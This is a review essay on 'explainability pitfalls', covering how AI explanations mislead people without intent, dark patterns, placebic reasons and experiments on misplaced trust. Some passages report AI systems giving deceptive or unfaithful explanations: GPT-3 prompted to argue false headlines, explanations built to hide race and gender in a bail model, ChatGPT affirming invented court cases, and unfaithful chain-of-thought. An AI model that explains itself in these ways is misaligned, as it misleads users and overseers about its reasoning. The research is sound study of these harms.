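# Explainability pitfalls: how AI explanations can mislead people when nobody means to deceive

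## What an explainability pitfall is and where the idea came from

An explainability pitfall is a harmful effect of an AI system's explanation that its designers neither intended nor foresaw. Upol Ehsan and Mark Riedl gave such effects this name in *Explainability pitfalls* (2024). In one example, people who watched videos of a robot crossing a field of boulders and lava judged it more intelligent because it displayed unlabelled numbers, even though they could not tell what the numbers meant. The researchers had included the numbers in good faith, as a baseline for comparison with two robots that used ordinary language, and the reaction surprised them.

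The term comes from explainable AI (XAI), a research area that tries to make the outputs and behaviour of AI systems understandable to people. Most modern systems learn from data, and what they learn is spread over so many internal values that even specialists cannot interpret it directly, which is why people call these systems black boxes. XAI researchers have built many tools to explain them. One common kind estimates how much each input, such as an applicant's income, pushed a decision up or down. Another highlights the regions of an image that most affected its classification. Many such explanations are post hoc, meaning that they are constructed after the fact for a model that stays opaque. Ehsan, Wintersberger and colleagues point out in *Human-Centered Explainable AI (HCXAI)*, their proposal for a 2022 workshop, that post hoc explanations put a decision into an accessible form but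 do not describe exactly how the model works.

Much of the case for XAI rests on trust. The common assumption has been that explanations help people judge when to trust a system. A doctor who can see why a system flagged a scan, for example, ought to be able to follow it when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Ehsan and Riedl think designers often rely on a cruder assumption in practice, that adoption comes from trust and trust comes from getting users to accept the system's output. Designers who reason this way can overlook whether the system deserves any trust.

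Human-centered explainable AI (HCXAI) is partly a reaction to this. Its proponents hold that whether a system is explainable depends on who receives the explanation and in what setting, as well as on the algorithm. Ehsan and colleagues ask, "Explainable to whom?" An engineer, a policy maker and a driver need different explanations of the same automated car. Timing also matters. In a study they cite of a disease-risk model, physicians' receptiveness to the output changed with stress and fatigue. HCXAI's proponents also think XAI developers have tended to design explanations for people like themselves. The idea of a pitfall follows almost directly, because if the effect of an explanation depends on the reader, a designer cannot work out that effect by studying the explanation alone.

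### The parts of the definition

Ehsan and Riedl define explainability pitfalls as "unanticipated negative downstream effects" of adding AI explanations, effects that emerge even when nobody intends to manipulate anyone.

"Unanticipated" describes what the designers knew. Ehsan and Riedl attribute the surprise to a lack of information, understanding or oversight, or a mix of these. Whether something counts as a pitfall therefore depends on the team and the time. The robot researchers fell into a pitfall, but a team that had read their study and still filled a screen with raw numbers would have little reason to be surprised by the same result.

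"Downstream" means that the harm occurs in what people go on to think and do. The robot's numbers were Q-values, a learning agent's estimates of how good each action would be in a given situation. The numbers were accurate, but the problem arose when viewers took the display of numbers as a sign that the robot was clever.

A pitfall differs from a dark pattern in that nobody intends to manipulate users. A dark pattern is an interface that someone deliberately designs to trick users into acting against their own interests. Ehsan and Riedl say that without a second term, researchers would have to class every harmful explanation as a dark pattern or else talk about unintentional dark patterns, which is close to a contradiction. They also argue that nobody can mitigate an effect without detecting it, or detect it without a concept of it. The last step overstates things a little, since the robot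 researchers found and described their effect before the term existed, but a name does help other people look for such effects.

Ehsan and Riedl list three kinds of harm. An explanation may lead users to act against their own interests or to make the decisions a third party wants. It may also influence them, without their noticing, through cognitive heuristics, the mental shortcuts people use in place of careful reasoning. The robot study illustrates only the third kind. Its participants watched videos of robots they could not control, so they had no chance to act against their own interests or in anyone else's. The study documents unwarranted trust, meaning trust that exceeds what the evidence about a system supports. It does not show overreliance, which is following a system's output when it is wrong, because a person can report high trust on a questionnaire and still check everything.

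Ehsan and Riedl also insist that "explanations themselves are not the pitfalls". They compare adding an explanation to changing the landscape a designer has to cross, where the new ground may have hidden holes. Explaining less is not the obvious lesson, because an explanation that misleads one reader in one setting may serve another well. This metaphor does not quite match the definition, in which a pitfall is the harmful effect itself. In the landscape, the pitfall is a hole that people may or may not fall into, and Ehsan and Riedl do write that a pitfall can exist without the harm ever happening. Later researchers have used the word both for the harm and for the design feature that can lead to it.

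On either reading, a pitfall becomes visible only after people use the explanation and respond in a way its designers did not expect. An engineer can check that a Q-value is correct without learning how a layperson will interpret it. Ehsan and Riedl say that nobody could have identified the robot pitfall without running the study, and they concede that nobody yet knows enough to predict when or why a given explanation will cause trouble.

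Ehsan and Riedl conclude that designers are not excused, even if they meant no harm and could not have known about the effect. A user who trusts a system too much may never find out, so if the designers do not look for the effect, probably no one will. They ask for "pitfall aware" design, which requires designers to expect surprises and check for them, but not to foresee each one. That seems a fair standard, although it gives little guidance on how much checking is enough.

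### From a preprint to a workshop theme

Ehsan and Riedl first set out the idea in a preprint, *Explainability Pitfalls* (2021), posted on 26 September. The journal *Patterns* published a fuller version on 14 June 2024, which keeps the core definition and the evidence from the robot study but adds material on institutions. In it, Ehsan and Riedl argue that organisations should stop treating user acceptance as the only way to get AI adopted. They also argue that users should be partners in design, because the effects of pitfalls arise from how users interpret what they see. They criticise the "move fast and break things" mindset but acknowledge that it persists because market pressure penalises caution. Where a company has no wish to do good for its own sake, they suggest pointing to the damage a scandal or a lawsuit could do. They still list a taxonomy of pitfalls as an open question.

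By then, researchers were regularly discussing the theme at the HCXAI workshops at CHI, the main academic conference on human-computer interaction. The first workshop, in 2021, drew over 100 participants from more than 14 countries, some of whom raised the concern that companies might "weaponize" explanations to induce too much trust. In the 2022 proposal, Ehsan and colleagues asked how to stop that, noted that "not all harms are intentional", and asked about explanations that trigger cognitive biases by accident. Deliberate misuse seems to have received more attention at first. One paper session in 2022 dealt with explanations as tools for dark patterns, and a year later the organisers asked for designs that could resist them.

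Language models changed the problem because anyone can now get a fluent explanation of anything by asking for one. In *Human-Centered Explainable AI (HCXAI)* (2024), the organisers of the fourth workshop wondered whether opening the black box was still a realistic goal. Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, a paper for that workshop, argues that asking a model to explain its own answer does not achieve this. When a user asks for the reason behind an answer, the model runs again and predicts more text, piece by piece. An explanation in the usual XAI sense would draw on the training data, the model's parameters or its internal activity while it produced the answer. If the model has no access to that information, its explanation cannot reflect it. Sarkar argues that asking for the answer and the explanation in a single prompt does not help, since the explanation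 is still not grounded in the mechanism that produced the answer.

Sarkar illustrates the damage with the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. They had tried to verify the cases by asking ChatGPT, which replied that the cases were real and could be found in legal databases.

The argument depends on its "if", and the evidence Sarkar cites is mixed. Several studies found models misreporting the reasons for their outputs, but in another, a model's own account of which inputs mattered did about as well as LIME, a standard XAI tool. Sarkar also says that presenting such text as a real explanation, where the user expects one, should count as a dark pattern. Under Ehsan and Riedl's test, it would be a dark pattern only if somebody meant to deceive, and otherwise a very common pitfall.

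In *New Frontiers of Human-centered Explainable AI (HCXAI)*, Ehsan, Watkins and colleagues (2025) put "XAI Hallucinations" in the title of the next workshop, borrowing the usual term for false statements that a language model presents confidently. CHI 2026 listed that year's HCXAI workshop under the subtitle "Re-examining XAI in the Era of Agentic AI". Agents are systems that plan several steps ahead, use tools with real consequences and coordinate with other systems. One of the workshop's papers, *Less Interaction But More Explanation* (2026), notes that people exchange fewer messages with an agent than with a chatbot. An agent can also play several communicative roles within one task, so a user may mistake it for the source of an action when it was only the channel, or the reverse. The paper lists over-trust, confusion about who did what and gaps in accountability as risks.

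Another workshop paper, *Chain-of-Thought* (2026), examines the step-by-step reasoning that many models write out before answering. Readers naturally take this text as a record of how the model reached its output. The paper argues that the text has no causal connection to the mechanism that produced the output and is held together by narrative coherence instead. It describes the result as a "fictional" explanation that maintains an illusion of intelligibility. The warning about readers is sound, but the claim that such text is *necessarily* non-causal goes too far. The written steps become part of the input from which the model produces its answer, so they can influence that answer even where they misdescribe the process.

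### MIRAGE

In March 2026, IUI 2026, a conference on intelligent user interfaces in Paphos, Cyprus, included a workshop on misleading explanations called MIRAGE (*Misleading Impacts Resulting from AI Generated Explanations*). Its four organisers, according to ACM IUI's *Workshops* listing, were Ehsan, Simone Stumpf of the University of Glasgow, Elizabeth Daly of IBM Research and Daniele Quercia of Nokia Bell Labs. They kept the division by intent between dark patterns and pitfalls, and added a division by level: errors can spread from one model to another, users can rely too heavily on a system, and institutions can acquire a false sense of security. The call for papers also invited evidence of null effects, where explanations made no difference, which was sensible because collecting only harms would give a lopsided picture.

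In *Advancing Pitfall-Aware Explanation Design for Human-Centered AI*, Anik and Bunt (2026) reviewed the literature and ran a study. Their review sorted known pitfalls into effects on users, such as overreliance, misinterpretation and frustration, and design faults, such as ambiguity, too much information and information that users can't act on. In the study, 32 people assessed AI systems using either short or detailed explanations of the data behind them. The detailed explanations raised perceived trust, fairness, understanding and learning. People preferred them even though they took more mental effort.

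By the usual measures that is a success. Anik and Bunt worry that the success may be partly an illusion, because people can feel they understand a system without understanding it, and some participants read selectively. The study shows how good ratings could hide a pitfall, but Anik and Bunt do not claim to have observed one. Their only objective check asked participants to critique the systems, which they admit is a weak proxy for comprehension, and no participant had to make a decision with consequences.

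Porfírio, Santos and Madeira (2026), in *Situational Vulnerability and Social Firewalls*, studied the question in Portuguese wine growing. They presented hypothetical cases to a focus group of 4 senior agronomists and 9 students. In one case, a system reports a pest with 95% confidence, but an inspection of the vines finds no symptoms. Even the senior agronomists expected to doubt their own judgment. One said, "Even having experience, I will doubt myself." The agronomists were more willing to overrule the system on familiar diseases, and they thought their liability to farmers would keep them checking, at least in the first year. The students were suspicious of fluent machine-written text. None of the 13 had used such a tool at work, so they were predicting their own behavior. Still, it is striking that experts expected a number to make them doubt themselves, much as numbers had impressed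 the robot's audience.

*Ceci n'est pas une explication* (Knight, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) stretches the concept further than any other MIRAGE paper, treating bad AI feedback to language learners as a source of explainability pitfalls. A learner who gets a past tense wrong may not know the verb form, may have misread the context or may have overlooked subject-verb agreement, and each mistake needs different help. A system that confidently gives the wrong diagnosis can entrench the misunderstanding, and the learner is the person least equipped to notice. Knight and colleagues use Ehsan and Riedl's term because nobody intends this. They describe patterns of failure from a preliminary evaluation of leading models but report no error rates and no results from learners, so the damage to learning is still a hypothesis. In the robot example, the numbers were correct and people read too much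 into them. Here the explanation itself is wrong, and a good enough teacher could in principle catch the error before any student saw it.

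## Whether harm depends on intent, on the explanation or on the reader

Ehsan and Riedl separate pitfalls from dark patterns by whether anyone meant to manipulate the user. Other researchers doubt that this is the most useful distinction. Some worry mainly about companies that mislead people on purpose. Others think a designer's intent makes little difference to the person misled, and they look for the fault in the explanation or in how people read it.

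### Companies with something to hide

In *Dark Patterns of Explainability, Transparency, and User Control for Intelligent Systems* (2019), Chromik, Eiband and colleagues start from a conflict of interest. An honest explanation costs money to build, may bring in no revenue, and can reveal things that damage a company's reputation or help its competitors. They doubt that the law can settle this conflict. If a right to explanation forces a reluctant company to explain its decisions, they expect the explanations to resemble the cookie settings on many websites, which offer a choice but make it tedious to exercise.

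They took five categories of dark pattern from earlier work on ordinary interfaces and imagined how each might look in an intelligent system:

- Nagging keeps interrupting the user. A navigation app offers to choose the best route and allows only two answers, "OK" and "Not now".
- Obstruction makes an explanation hard to find or use. A website answers a question about its recommendations with pages of technical text about its algorithm.
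- Sneaking hides another purpose inside the explanation. A map app explains a route by listing shops along the way that the user has visited before.
- Interface interference favours the option the company prefers. An automated financial adviser preselects "hide explanations" at sign-up, supposedly to keep the screen uncluttered.
- Forced action makes the user do something first. An online shop shows the factors behind a recommendation only after the customer has placed the order.

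These are invented cases, and Chromik and colleagues give no estimate of how often real products behave this way. Several of the cases keep an explanation away from the user without misleading anyone about its content. The argument about incentives is still a good reason to put deliberate design first. An honest mistake can lead users to trust too much or too little, and a well-meaning team will want to fix it, whereas a company with a commercial interest pushes users in the same direction every time and has a reason to keep whatever works.

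Dark patterns are hard to recognise. Chromik and colleagues define them by their purpose, but they also describe a dilemma that honest designers face too. A machine-learning system may have hundreds of input variables. An explanation that covers all of them becomes the long, unreadable text that they class as obstruction, while one that covers only a few may give the user a skewed picture, which they also count as a dark pattern. Every designer has to do one or the other, so nobody can identify bad faith from the screen alone.

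### What intent is good for

The contradiction in "unintentional dark pattern" is a fairly weak argument for a separate word, since researchers could redefine the old one. A better argument is that intentional and unintentional harm probably need different remedies. Suppose a user test shows that people trust a medical system more when it reports its confidence to three decimal places. A team acting in good faith will drop the decimals, while a team that only wants sales will add more. Training and user research can help the first team but would only make the second more effective. Rules or penalties seem more likely to change the second team's behaviour.

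*Explainability Pitfalls* acknowledges that anyone can turn a pitfall into a dark pattern by using it deliberately, for instance by showing manipulated numbers to users who trust numbers. The effect on the user may be the same whether or not anyone intended it. Knowing the intent helps us predict how the people responsible are likely to react when somebody points the effect out.

### Good explanations that deceive

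Masters, Gallagher and colleagues (2025) focus more on technique than on motives in *Rethinking Explainable AI*. Designers of human-centred explanations draw on social science showing that people prefer explanations that pick out a few causes, contrast one option with another, leave out probabilities and sound like conversation. Masters and colleagues argue that anyone who knows these preferences also knows how to mislead people.

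In one experiment, 50 people recruited online each looked at a map showing several routes with travel times and picked one. An AI agent then recommended a route, usually a longer one, and the participant chose again. The researchers had in mind a shop owner who pays to have traffic sent past the shop. One agent compared its route only with slower ones. Another discussed topography, traffic signals and distance optimisation at length. Everything it said was true, but none of it was a reason to take that route. Each of these two agents changed people's choices more than 43% of the time. The rate was 15% for an agent that recited formulas and 18% for one that praised the driver's "discerning taste". Of the 50 participants, 44 changed their minds at least once. Asked which agent they would install in their own car, 40% chose the long-winded one, more than chose any other.

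Some of this behaviour may have been reasonable. The map showed only travel times, so a participant could have assumed that the agent knew about something else, such as roadworks, and nobody had to drive the longer route. Masters and colleagues also tested an agent that made a bad recommendation with no explicit explanation, next to a plain table ranking the routes by speed. This agent changed people's choices 10.7% of the time. The gap suggests that much of the persuasion came from the explanations, although the table also made a slow route easier to spot.

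The researchers designed these agents to deceive. But an honest engineer trying to be thorough could easily have written the same long-winded text, and it would probably have been just as persuasive, because participants saw only the text.

Tekkesinoglu (2026), in *When Explanations Deceive*, calls such effects deception even when nobody intends them. Deceptive explanations can arise from malice, but also from the interaction of technical limitations, human biases and organisational priorities. Ehsan and Riedl could object that deception requires a deceiver, just as a dark pattern requires intent, but people also use the word without implying a deceiver, as when they say that appearances deceive. Tekkesinoglu still takes intent into account, distinguishing unintentional deception, which comes from the limits of XAI methods and from human factors, from intentional deception by fabrication,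 concealment or manipulation. Tekkesinoglu treats intent as a matter of degree, with a grey area between accident and fraud where people know the limitations of an XAI method and wilfully ignore or exploit them.

### An empty reason

The placebic explanation is a good test case for this dispute. It is a sentence with the form of a reason that conveys no information, and the idea comes from an experiment at a university photocopier. Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, had a researcher approach 120 people who were about to use the machine and ask to go first. Some heard only the request. Others heard a real reason, "because I'm in a rush", or an empty one, "because I have to make copies". The favour counted as small if the researcher had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and as large if the researcher had more. The share who agreed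 was as follows:

| Reason given | Small favour | Large favour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 24% |
| "because I have to make copies" | 93% | 24% |
| "because I'm in a rush" | 94% | 42% |

The empty reason had no effect when the favour was large. This result matters at least as much as the one for the small favour, which discussions of AI explanations tend to focus on. If the pattern carries over to software, a placebic explanation should work best on decisions people don't much care about.

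The evidence is also weaker than the experiment's fame suggests. A post on a Columbia University statistics blog, *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), combines the results for small and large favours and finds that the empty reason raised compliance by 12.5 percentage points, with a standard error of 11. A gap that size could easily be noise, and according to the post, there is no real reason to expect it to replicate. Langer and colleagues set out to vary how much effort the request involved, so it was legitimate for them to look at small favours separately, but their claim covers only small favours.

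Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested the idea in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*. (Eiband and Buschek also worked on the dark-pattern paper.) Thirty people with IT backgrounds used a mock-up of a nutrition app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight. She disliked salad and preferred to avoid it if this did not affect the result too much. For lunch, the app recommended a salad and offered two alternatives. Ten people saw no explanations, and ten saw placebic ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." The other ten saw real explanations, which mentioned calories and nutritional values and gave the system's certainty.

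Nobody in the group without explanations chose the salad, while four people in each of the other groups did. In the questionnaire, two of the ten people without explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine in the placebic group and all ten in the group with real explanations. Eight people in the placebic group felt they had understood how the app processed the data, although the app had given them no information about this. Only six people in the group with real explanations felt they had understood it.

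Because the groups were so small, Eiband and colleagues describe their results without running statistical tests. Chance could explain the difference in how many people picked the salad. If the placebic text made no difference, and four of the 20 people in the placebic and no-explanation groups would have picked the salad either way, all four would end up in the same group about 9% of the time.

A bigger problem with the wording is that both the placebic and the real explanations promised the user the "best result" with the recommended meal. That promise was relevant because the mother was willing to eat salad if avoiding it would slow her progress too much. All four people who chose the salad in the placebic group said they wanted the best possible result for her, so they may have been responding to the promise rather than the empty "because". It is also not obvious that they chose badly.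 People given these texts reported more trust and sometimes followed the app, but the study does not show that they relied on it when it was wrong.

Even so, the sentence about details being "necessary for the algorithm" shows how the three views differ. In the study it was a control, which let the researchers compare a real explanation with an empty one. In an ordinary app it might be careless filler that a developer typed because the design had a space for an explanation. If a company used it to get more personal data than it needs, it would be a trick. Chromik and colleagues would ask who profits from the sentence, and Ehsan and Riedl would ask what its author intended. On Tekkesinoglu's broader view, it could deceive people in all three settings. Eiband and colleagues also suggest a harmless use, as a placeholder until the system has enough information about a new user to give a real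 explanation.

A user who sees the sentence on a phone cannot tell these cases apart. Researchers have to study users, not the author's motives, to find out whether the sentence does harm. Motives matter later, when somebody has to decide whether to retrain a developer or fine a company.

### Between accident and malice

Ehsan and Riedl's boundary between intentional dark patterns and unintentional pitfalls becomes less clear once incentives are considered. They write that intent can come from perverse incentives as well as from outright trickery, such as when product growth and adoption are put ahead of responsible stewardship. A team that never wanted to fool anyone could therefore be producing dark patterns because its bonuses depend on sign-ups. Later in the same paper, however, they say that incentives to pursue adoption at all costs may induce pitfalls, and they want designers to learn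 to resist them. The same incentive could thus put a harm in either category. They could resolve this by saying that an incentive becomes intent once people realise what it is leading them to do, but they do not say this explicitly.

Some teams have reason to expect a misleading effect but do not intend it, and their cases are neither pitfalls nor dark patterns. A team that has read the robot study and still displays unlabelled numbers can hardly call the effect unanticipated, so it is not a pitfall. If the team only wanted to avoid a redesign, it is not a dark pattern either. The ordinary word for this is negligence, or recklessness if the team knew the risk and went ahead anyway.

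This gap grows with every published study, because each one makes a previously unexpected risk known. Under a strict reading of the definition, a team even benefits from ignoring the research, since it can go on being surprised. Ehsan and Riedl clearly don't want that result, and they warn against treating a lack of intent as an excuse. A simple fix would be to ask what a careful team would have anticipated, rather than what this team anticipated. Tekkesinoglu's grey area works well for people who know about a limitation and ignore it, but less well for a team that never looked for one.

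Tekkesinoglu points out that auditors and regulators find it difficult to distinguish strategic misuse from a choice of method made in good faith. An example from Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2026), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, shows why. A bank rejects a loan application and tells the applicant that she would have succeeded with an income above $3,000, ten more years in her job and a loan $100,000 smaller. This is true, but she would also have succeeded if she had been a man, and the bank deliberately leaves that out. A developer might instead filter out gender for a decent reason, such as wanting to tell applicants only about things they can change. The applicant would receive the same explanation, and it would hide the same discrimination.

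### Blaming the explanation or the reader

An explanation is easier to examine than a motive, so it makes sense to look for the fault there. Martens and colleagues list seven defects: an explanation may be unfaithful to the model, irrelevant, unstable, incoherent, unnecessary or cherry-picked, or it may reveal information that should stay private.

They trace other harms to these defects besides too much trust. In one example, a credit officer receives a list of the 20 inputs that most affected a prediction, with scores from a popular XAI tool called SHAP. The officer cannot make sense of the scores, decides that the model is no good and ignores it, although it would have improved the bank's lending. This misplaced distrust is the opposite of what happened with the robot's numbers. In another example, which has nothing to do with trust, a hospital technician requests several explanations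 for the same patient, combines them with publicly known facts, and works out that the patient is a colleague with a high-risk genetic condition. Both examples are illustrations, not documented incidents, and Martens and colleagues say that researchers still need to find out how frequent and severe such harms are.

An explanation can also be accurate in every detail and still be bad by these standards. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, built a model that predicts whether law graduates will pass the bar exam. It predicts that Black men will fail and that everyone else will pass. Its accuracy is 93.7%, lower than the 94.8% it would score by predicting that everyone will pass. In the study, 83 people saw the model's predictions with varying amounts of true but unhelpful information. The fullest version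 added accuracy statistics, charts of the candidate's grades and other attributes, and profiles of similar candidates. People who saw it agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, against 69.5% for the others, and they were more likely to follow the model when it was wrong.

Of the 28 people who saw the least information, 12 noticed a problem with race or gender. Fewer people noticed one in the groups that saw more information. Nobody in any group worked out exactly how the model made its decisions.

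Correll and colleagues chose irrelevant information in order to mislead, and they left out the measures that would have exposed the model. Yet a conscientious developer might build roughly the same dashboard, with accuracy figures, charts and similar cases. Checking that each item was true would not have revealed the problem.

Several of the defects that Martens and colleagues identify depend on who is reading, so the explanation is not always at fault. A table of SHAP scores is incoherent to a customer but may be clear to a data scientist. Martens and colleagues accept this, since they define a good explanation as one that fits the recipient's mental model. In one of their cases, a model predicts a low risk of reoffending, and the explanation lists unstable employment, weak community support and a criminal record as the most important features. A judge sees the list and throws out a plea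 agreement. The list might have been accurate, but the judge seems to have read it without looking at the prediction it was meant to explain.

Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024), in *Why do explanations fail?*, sort failures into system-specific and user-specific ones. They argue that an explanation succeeds only if the model predicts accurately, the explanation is faithful to the model and meets the user's needs, and the user understands it properly. User-specific failures can happen even when everything technical works. The explanation may come in a form the user did not want, contradict what an expert already believes, or set off a cognitive bias. For example, they cite research in which people found longer explanations more plausible than shorter ones. Biases can also reduce trust, as when people give too much weight to a weakness that the system reveals early on.

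The robot's accurate Q-values would probably count as a user-specific failure. That seems harsh on the users, who saw only unlabeled numbers. Better-educated users would not have solved the problem either, since Ehsan and Riedl report that the numbers impressed people with and without an AI background. The first group associated mathematics with logical thinking, while the second took the numbers' obscurity as a sign of intelligence.

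Bove and colleagues think some failures cannot be assigned to one side. Their best example is instability, where two cases that look alike receive very different explanations. Sometimes the tool that generates the explanations causes this, because it relies on random sampling and gives a slightly different answer each time. Sometimes the model treats the two cases differently, and the explanation is accurate. And sometimes the cases look alike only to the user, whose idea of similarity differs from the one built into the model. In that last situation, the model, the tool and the user may each be reasonable, and the problem is the mismatch between them.

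Misdiagnosing a problem can lead people to fix the wrong thing. Bove and colleagues describe researchers who noticed that SHAP and a rival tool, LIME, often disagreed about the same model, and responded by training new models on which the two tools would agree. Bove and colleagues find this surprising, since people normally use such tools to learn about a model rather than choosing a model to suit them.

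## What experiments show about explanations and misplaced trust

Researchers disagree about why people follow AI systems that explain themselves. Some think people take an explanation as a sign of competence, so they trust the system more because it gives a reason and don't look hard at the reason itself. The photocopier and nutrition-app experiments, which used empty reasons, fit this account at least loosely. Others think people decide how much effort to put into checking. If an explanation makes an answer easy to check, people check it and catch mistakes they would otherwise miss.

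The meta-analysis *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025) points out exceptions even to the basic claim that explanations raise trust. A rise in trust would not show whether people take an explanation as a sign that the system is competent or use it to check the answer, because either way they should agree more often with a system that is right. When the system is wrong, explanations should lead more people to accept its answer if they are taken as a sign of competence, but fewer if they are used for checking. The most useful experiments therefore include wrong answers and count how many people accept them.

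### The robots and their numbers

In the robot study behind Ehsan and Riedl's main example, *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024), participants only gave their impressions. The study asked 96 students from an AI course and 83 people without AI training to imagine that they were stranded on another planet and depended on robots to fetch their food. They watched videos of three robots that took identical actions, and saw each robot both succeed and fail. One robot gave a reason for each move in everyday language. Another only stated its move, as in "I will move right." The third displayed only Q-values, its numerical estimates of the future reward from each action.

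Suppose a robot's Q-values are 2.1 for left, 7.4 for right, −5.0 for forward and 3.0 for waiting. The robot picks the highest and moves right. Someone who knows what the numbers mean can tell that right is clearly the best-rated move and that forward looks bad. They can't tell whether the trouble ahead is lava or a boulder, because the robot stores the values without the reasons for them. They also can't tell whether the estimates are any good, since a badly trained robot would display numbers that look just as precise. The participants had even less information, because they weren't told what the numbers were or which number belonged to which move.

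Participants ranked the robots from first to third on five measures. In the table, "level" means that the rankings did not differ significantly.

| Measure | AI students | People without AI training |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the robot | Reasons first; actions and numbers level | Reasons and actions level; numbers last |
| Friendliness | Reasons, then actions, then numbers | Reasons, then actions, then numbers |
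| Intelligence | Reasons, then numbers, then actions | All level |
| Willingness to give a second chance | Reasons first; actions and numbers level | Reasons and actions level; numbers last |
| Understandability | Reasons, then actions, then numbers | Reasons and actions level; numbers last |

The robot with the numbers came last overall. It beat another robot only once, when the AI students ranked it above the action-stating robot for intelligence, even though they found it harder to understand. People without AI training never ranked it significantly above any other robot. Ehsan and colleagues say that both groups had "unwarranted faith in numbers", which sounds like a bigger effect than the rankings show.

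The written comments more strongly suggest that some people treated the numbers as a sign of credibility. People associated the numbers with logic or were impressed by how obscure they were. Many AI students also thought they could use them to debug the robot, though only a small minority worked out how the numbers related to its moves. Some people without AI training thought numbers were more precise than words.

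Ehsan and colleagues regard the robot that gave reasons as the better design, and the AI students ranked it the most intelligent of the three. But all three robots made their decisions in the same way, so its higher ranking was as unfounded as any undeserved credit a robot got for showing numbers. A separate language system wrote the reasons and was designed to sound like a person thinking aloud. People enjoyed the personality in lines such as "I'm not just winning at life, I'm biwinning!"

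### True facts about a bad model

Participants in the bar-exam experiment by Correll and colleagues made decisions, unlike those in the robot study. Each participant saw eight candidates and the model's prediction for each, and judged whether each candidate would pass.

The discrimination made the model less accurate than passing everybody would be. The model passes every candidate except Black men, whom it always fails. This adds a correct prediction for each Black man who really did fail and an error for each who passed, and more of them passed than failed. The gap in accuracy is 1.1 percentage points, or roughly 220 extra mistakes over the 20,000 candidates in the dataset.

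One group of 28 people saw little more than the candidate's profile and the prediction. A second group of 27 also saw accuracy statistics, and a third group of 28 saw all of this plus charts and profiles of similar candidates. The third group agreed with the model most. Its overreliance was 89.3%, against 75.3% for the other two groups combined. The second group's trust ratings did not differ significantly from those of either other group.

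The profiles of similar candidates could mislead people even though the facts in them were true. They gave the candidates' real exam results, not the model's predictions, so a Black man who had passed would appear as a pass although the model would have predicted that he failed.

People's views on fairness changed less than their behaviour. The group with the least information rated the model's fairness across races at 3.9 on a seven-point scale, while both other groups rated it at 4.8, a significant effect. Ratings of gender bias, overall bias and ethics did not differ significantly. With fewer than 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Because it used deliberately misleading material, it also cannot show how often well-meaning designers produce such a screen.

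Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) found in *How do I fool you?* that an explanation can match a model's outputs and still mislead. They built a model for bail decisions that used race and gender, then wrote an explanation that left both out and relied on other facts, such as previous time in jail. Because those facts are correlated with race and gender, a different set of rules can reach nearly the same decisions, and the explanation agreed with the model in 98.2% of cases. Of the law students who saw the misleading explanation, 88% would have trusted the model enough to deploy it, compared with 9.1% of those who saw its real rules. The groups were small, with 41 students spread over four versions.

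Another of those versions matched the model about equally well but mentioned race and gender, and only 10% of the students who saw it trusted the model. This is evidence against the idea that any explanation will win trust. The students evidently read the explanations, and the misleading version worked because it left out race and gender, which they would have objected to.

### Reasons to believe a false headline

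*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on how people respond when an AI system argues for a wrong answer. The 589 participants each rated 20 statements, either news headlines or trivia, from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). An AI system then gave its verdict, and participants could revise their ratings. Some participants saw only the verdict, while others also saw a reason written by GPT-3, an early large language model. For the deceptive cases, the researchers prompted GPT-3 to argue that a true statement was false or that a false one was true.

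The main results come from 11,780 ratings of headlines. A wrong verdict on its own raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding an explanation increased these effects by 0.32 and 0.72 points respectively, so most of the change in belief came from the verdict alone.

Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. They did not preregister this comparison, and the difference may be partly an artefact. Someone who already thinks a true headline is probably true has little room to change their rating when an honest explanation confirms it, but a lot when a deceptive one contradicts it.

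The finding about logic is more informative. An explanation is logically valid if the verdict must follow when the explanation is true. "The council has banned bicycles because many towns have traffic problems" is invalid, since towns can have traffic problems without banning anything. If people responded only to the form of a reason, invalid explanations should have worked as well as valid ones. But belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower when the deceptive explanation was invalid. For true headlines, the difference was not significant.

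So people did some checking, and logic was one of the few things they could check, since the system gave them no sources. People who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were not significantly harder to mislead. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were somewhat more likely to believe a false headline after reading a deceptive explanation of it.

The researchers kept only the more coherent of GPT-3's explanations, so participants saw close to the best deceptive explanations the model could write. Newer models write much better, and a mistaken model can produce similar text without anyone asking it to deceive.

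### When checking is cheap

The clearest evidence that explanations can reduce misplaced trust comes from five maze experiments with 731 people in total, reported in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022). Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI suggested one. It was wrong about a fifth of the time. In some versions, it also highlighted the path to its chosen exit. When the suggestion was wrong, that path ran through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake.

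In mazes of 10 by 10 and 25 by 25 squares, highlighting made no detectable difference to overreliance. In mazes of 50 by 50, it reduced it. Vasconcelos and colleagues explain this in terms of costs and benefits. In a small maze, people can find the exit themselves with about as much effort as it takes to check the highlighted path. In a huge one, checking is far easier than solving. Their other results fit this explanation:

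- When the AI gave its path as a written list ("left, up, right..."), which is tedious to trace, people relied on wrong suggestions about as much as they did with no explanation.
- When the reward for a correct answer rose from 1 cent to 50 cents, overreliance fell.
- When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong suggestion, although only 15 people saw this version.

The written list did not increase overreliance. This is also a problem for the badge account, which predicts that even a useless explanation will do so. However, Vasconcelos and colleagues had deliberately removed features known to affect trust and let people practise with feedback on their answers. A polished commercial product might have a different effect.

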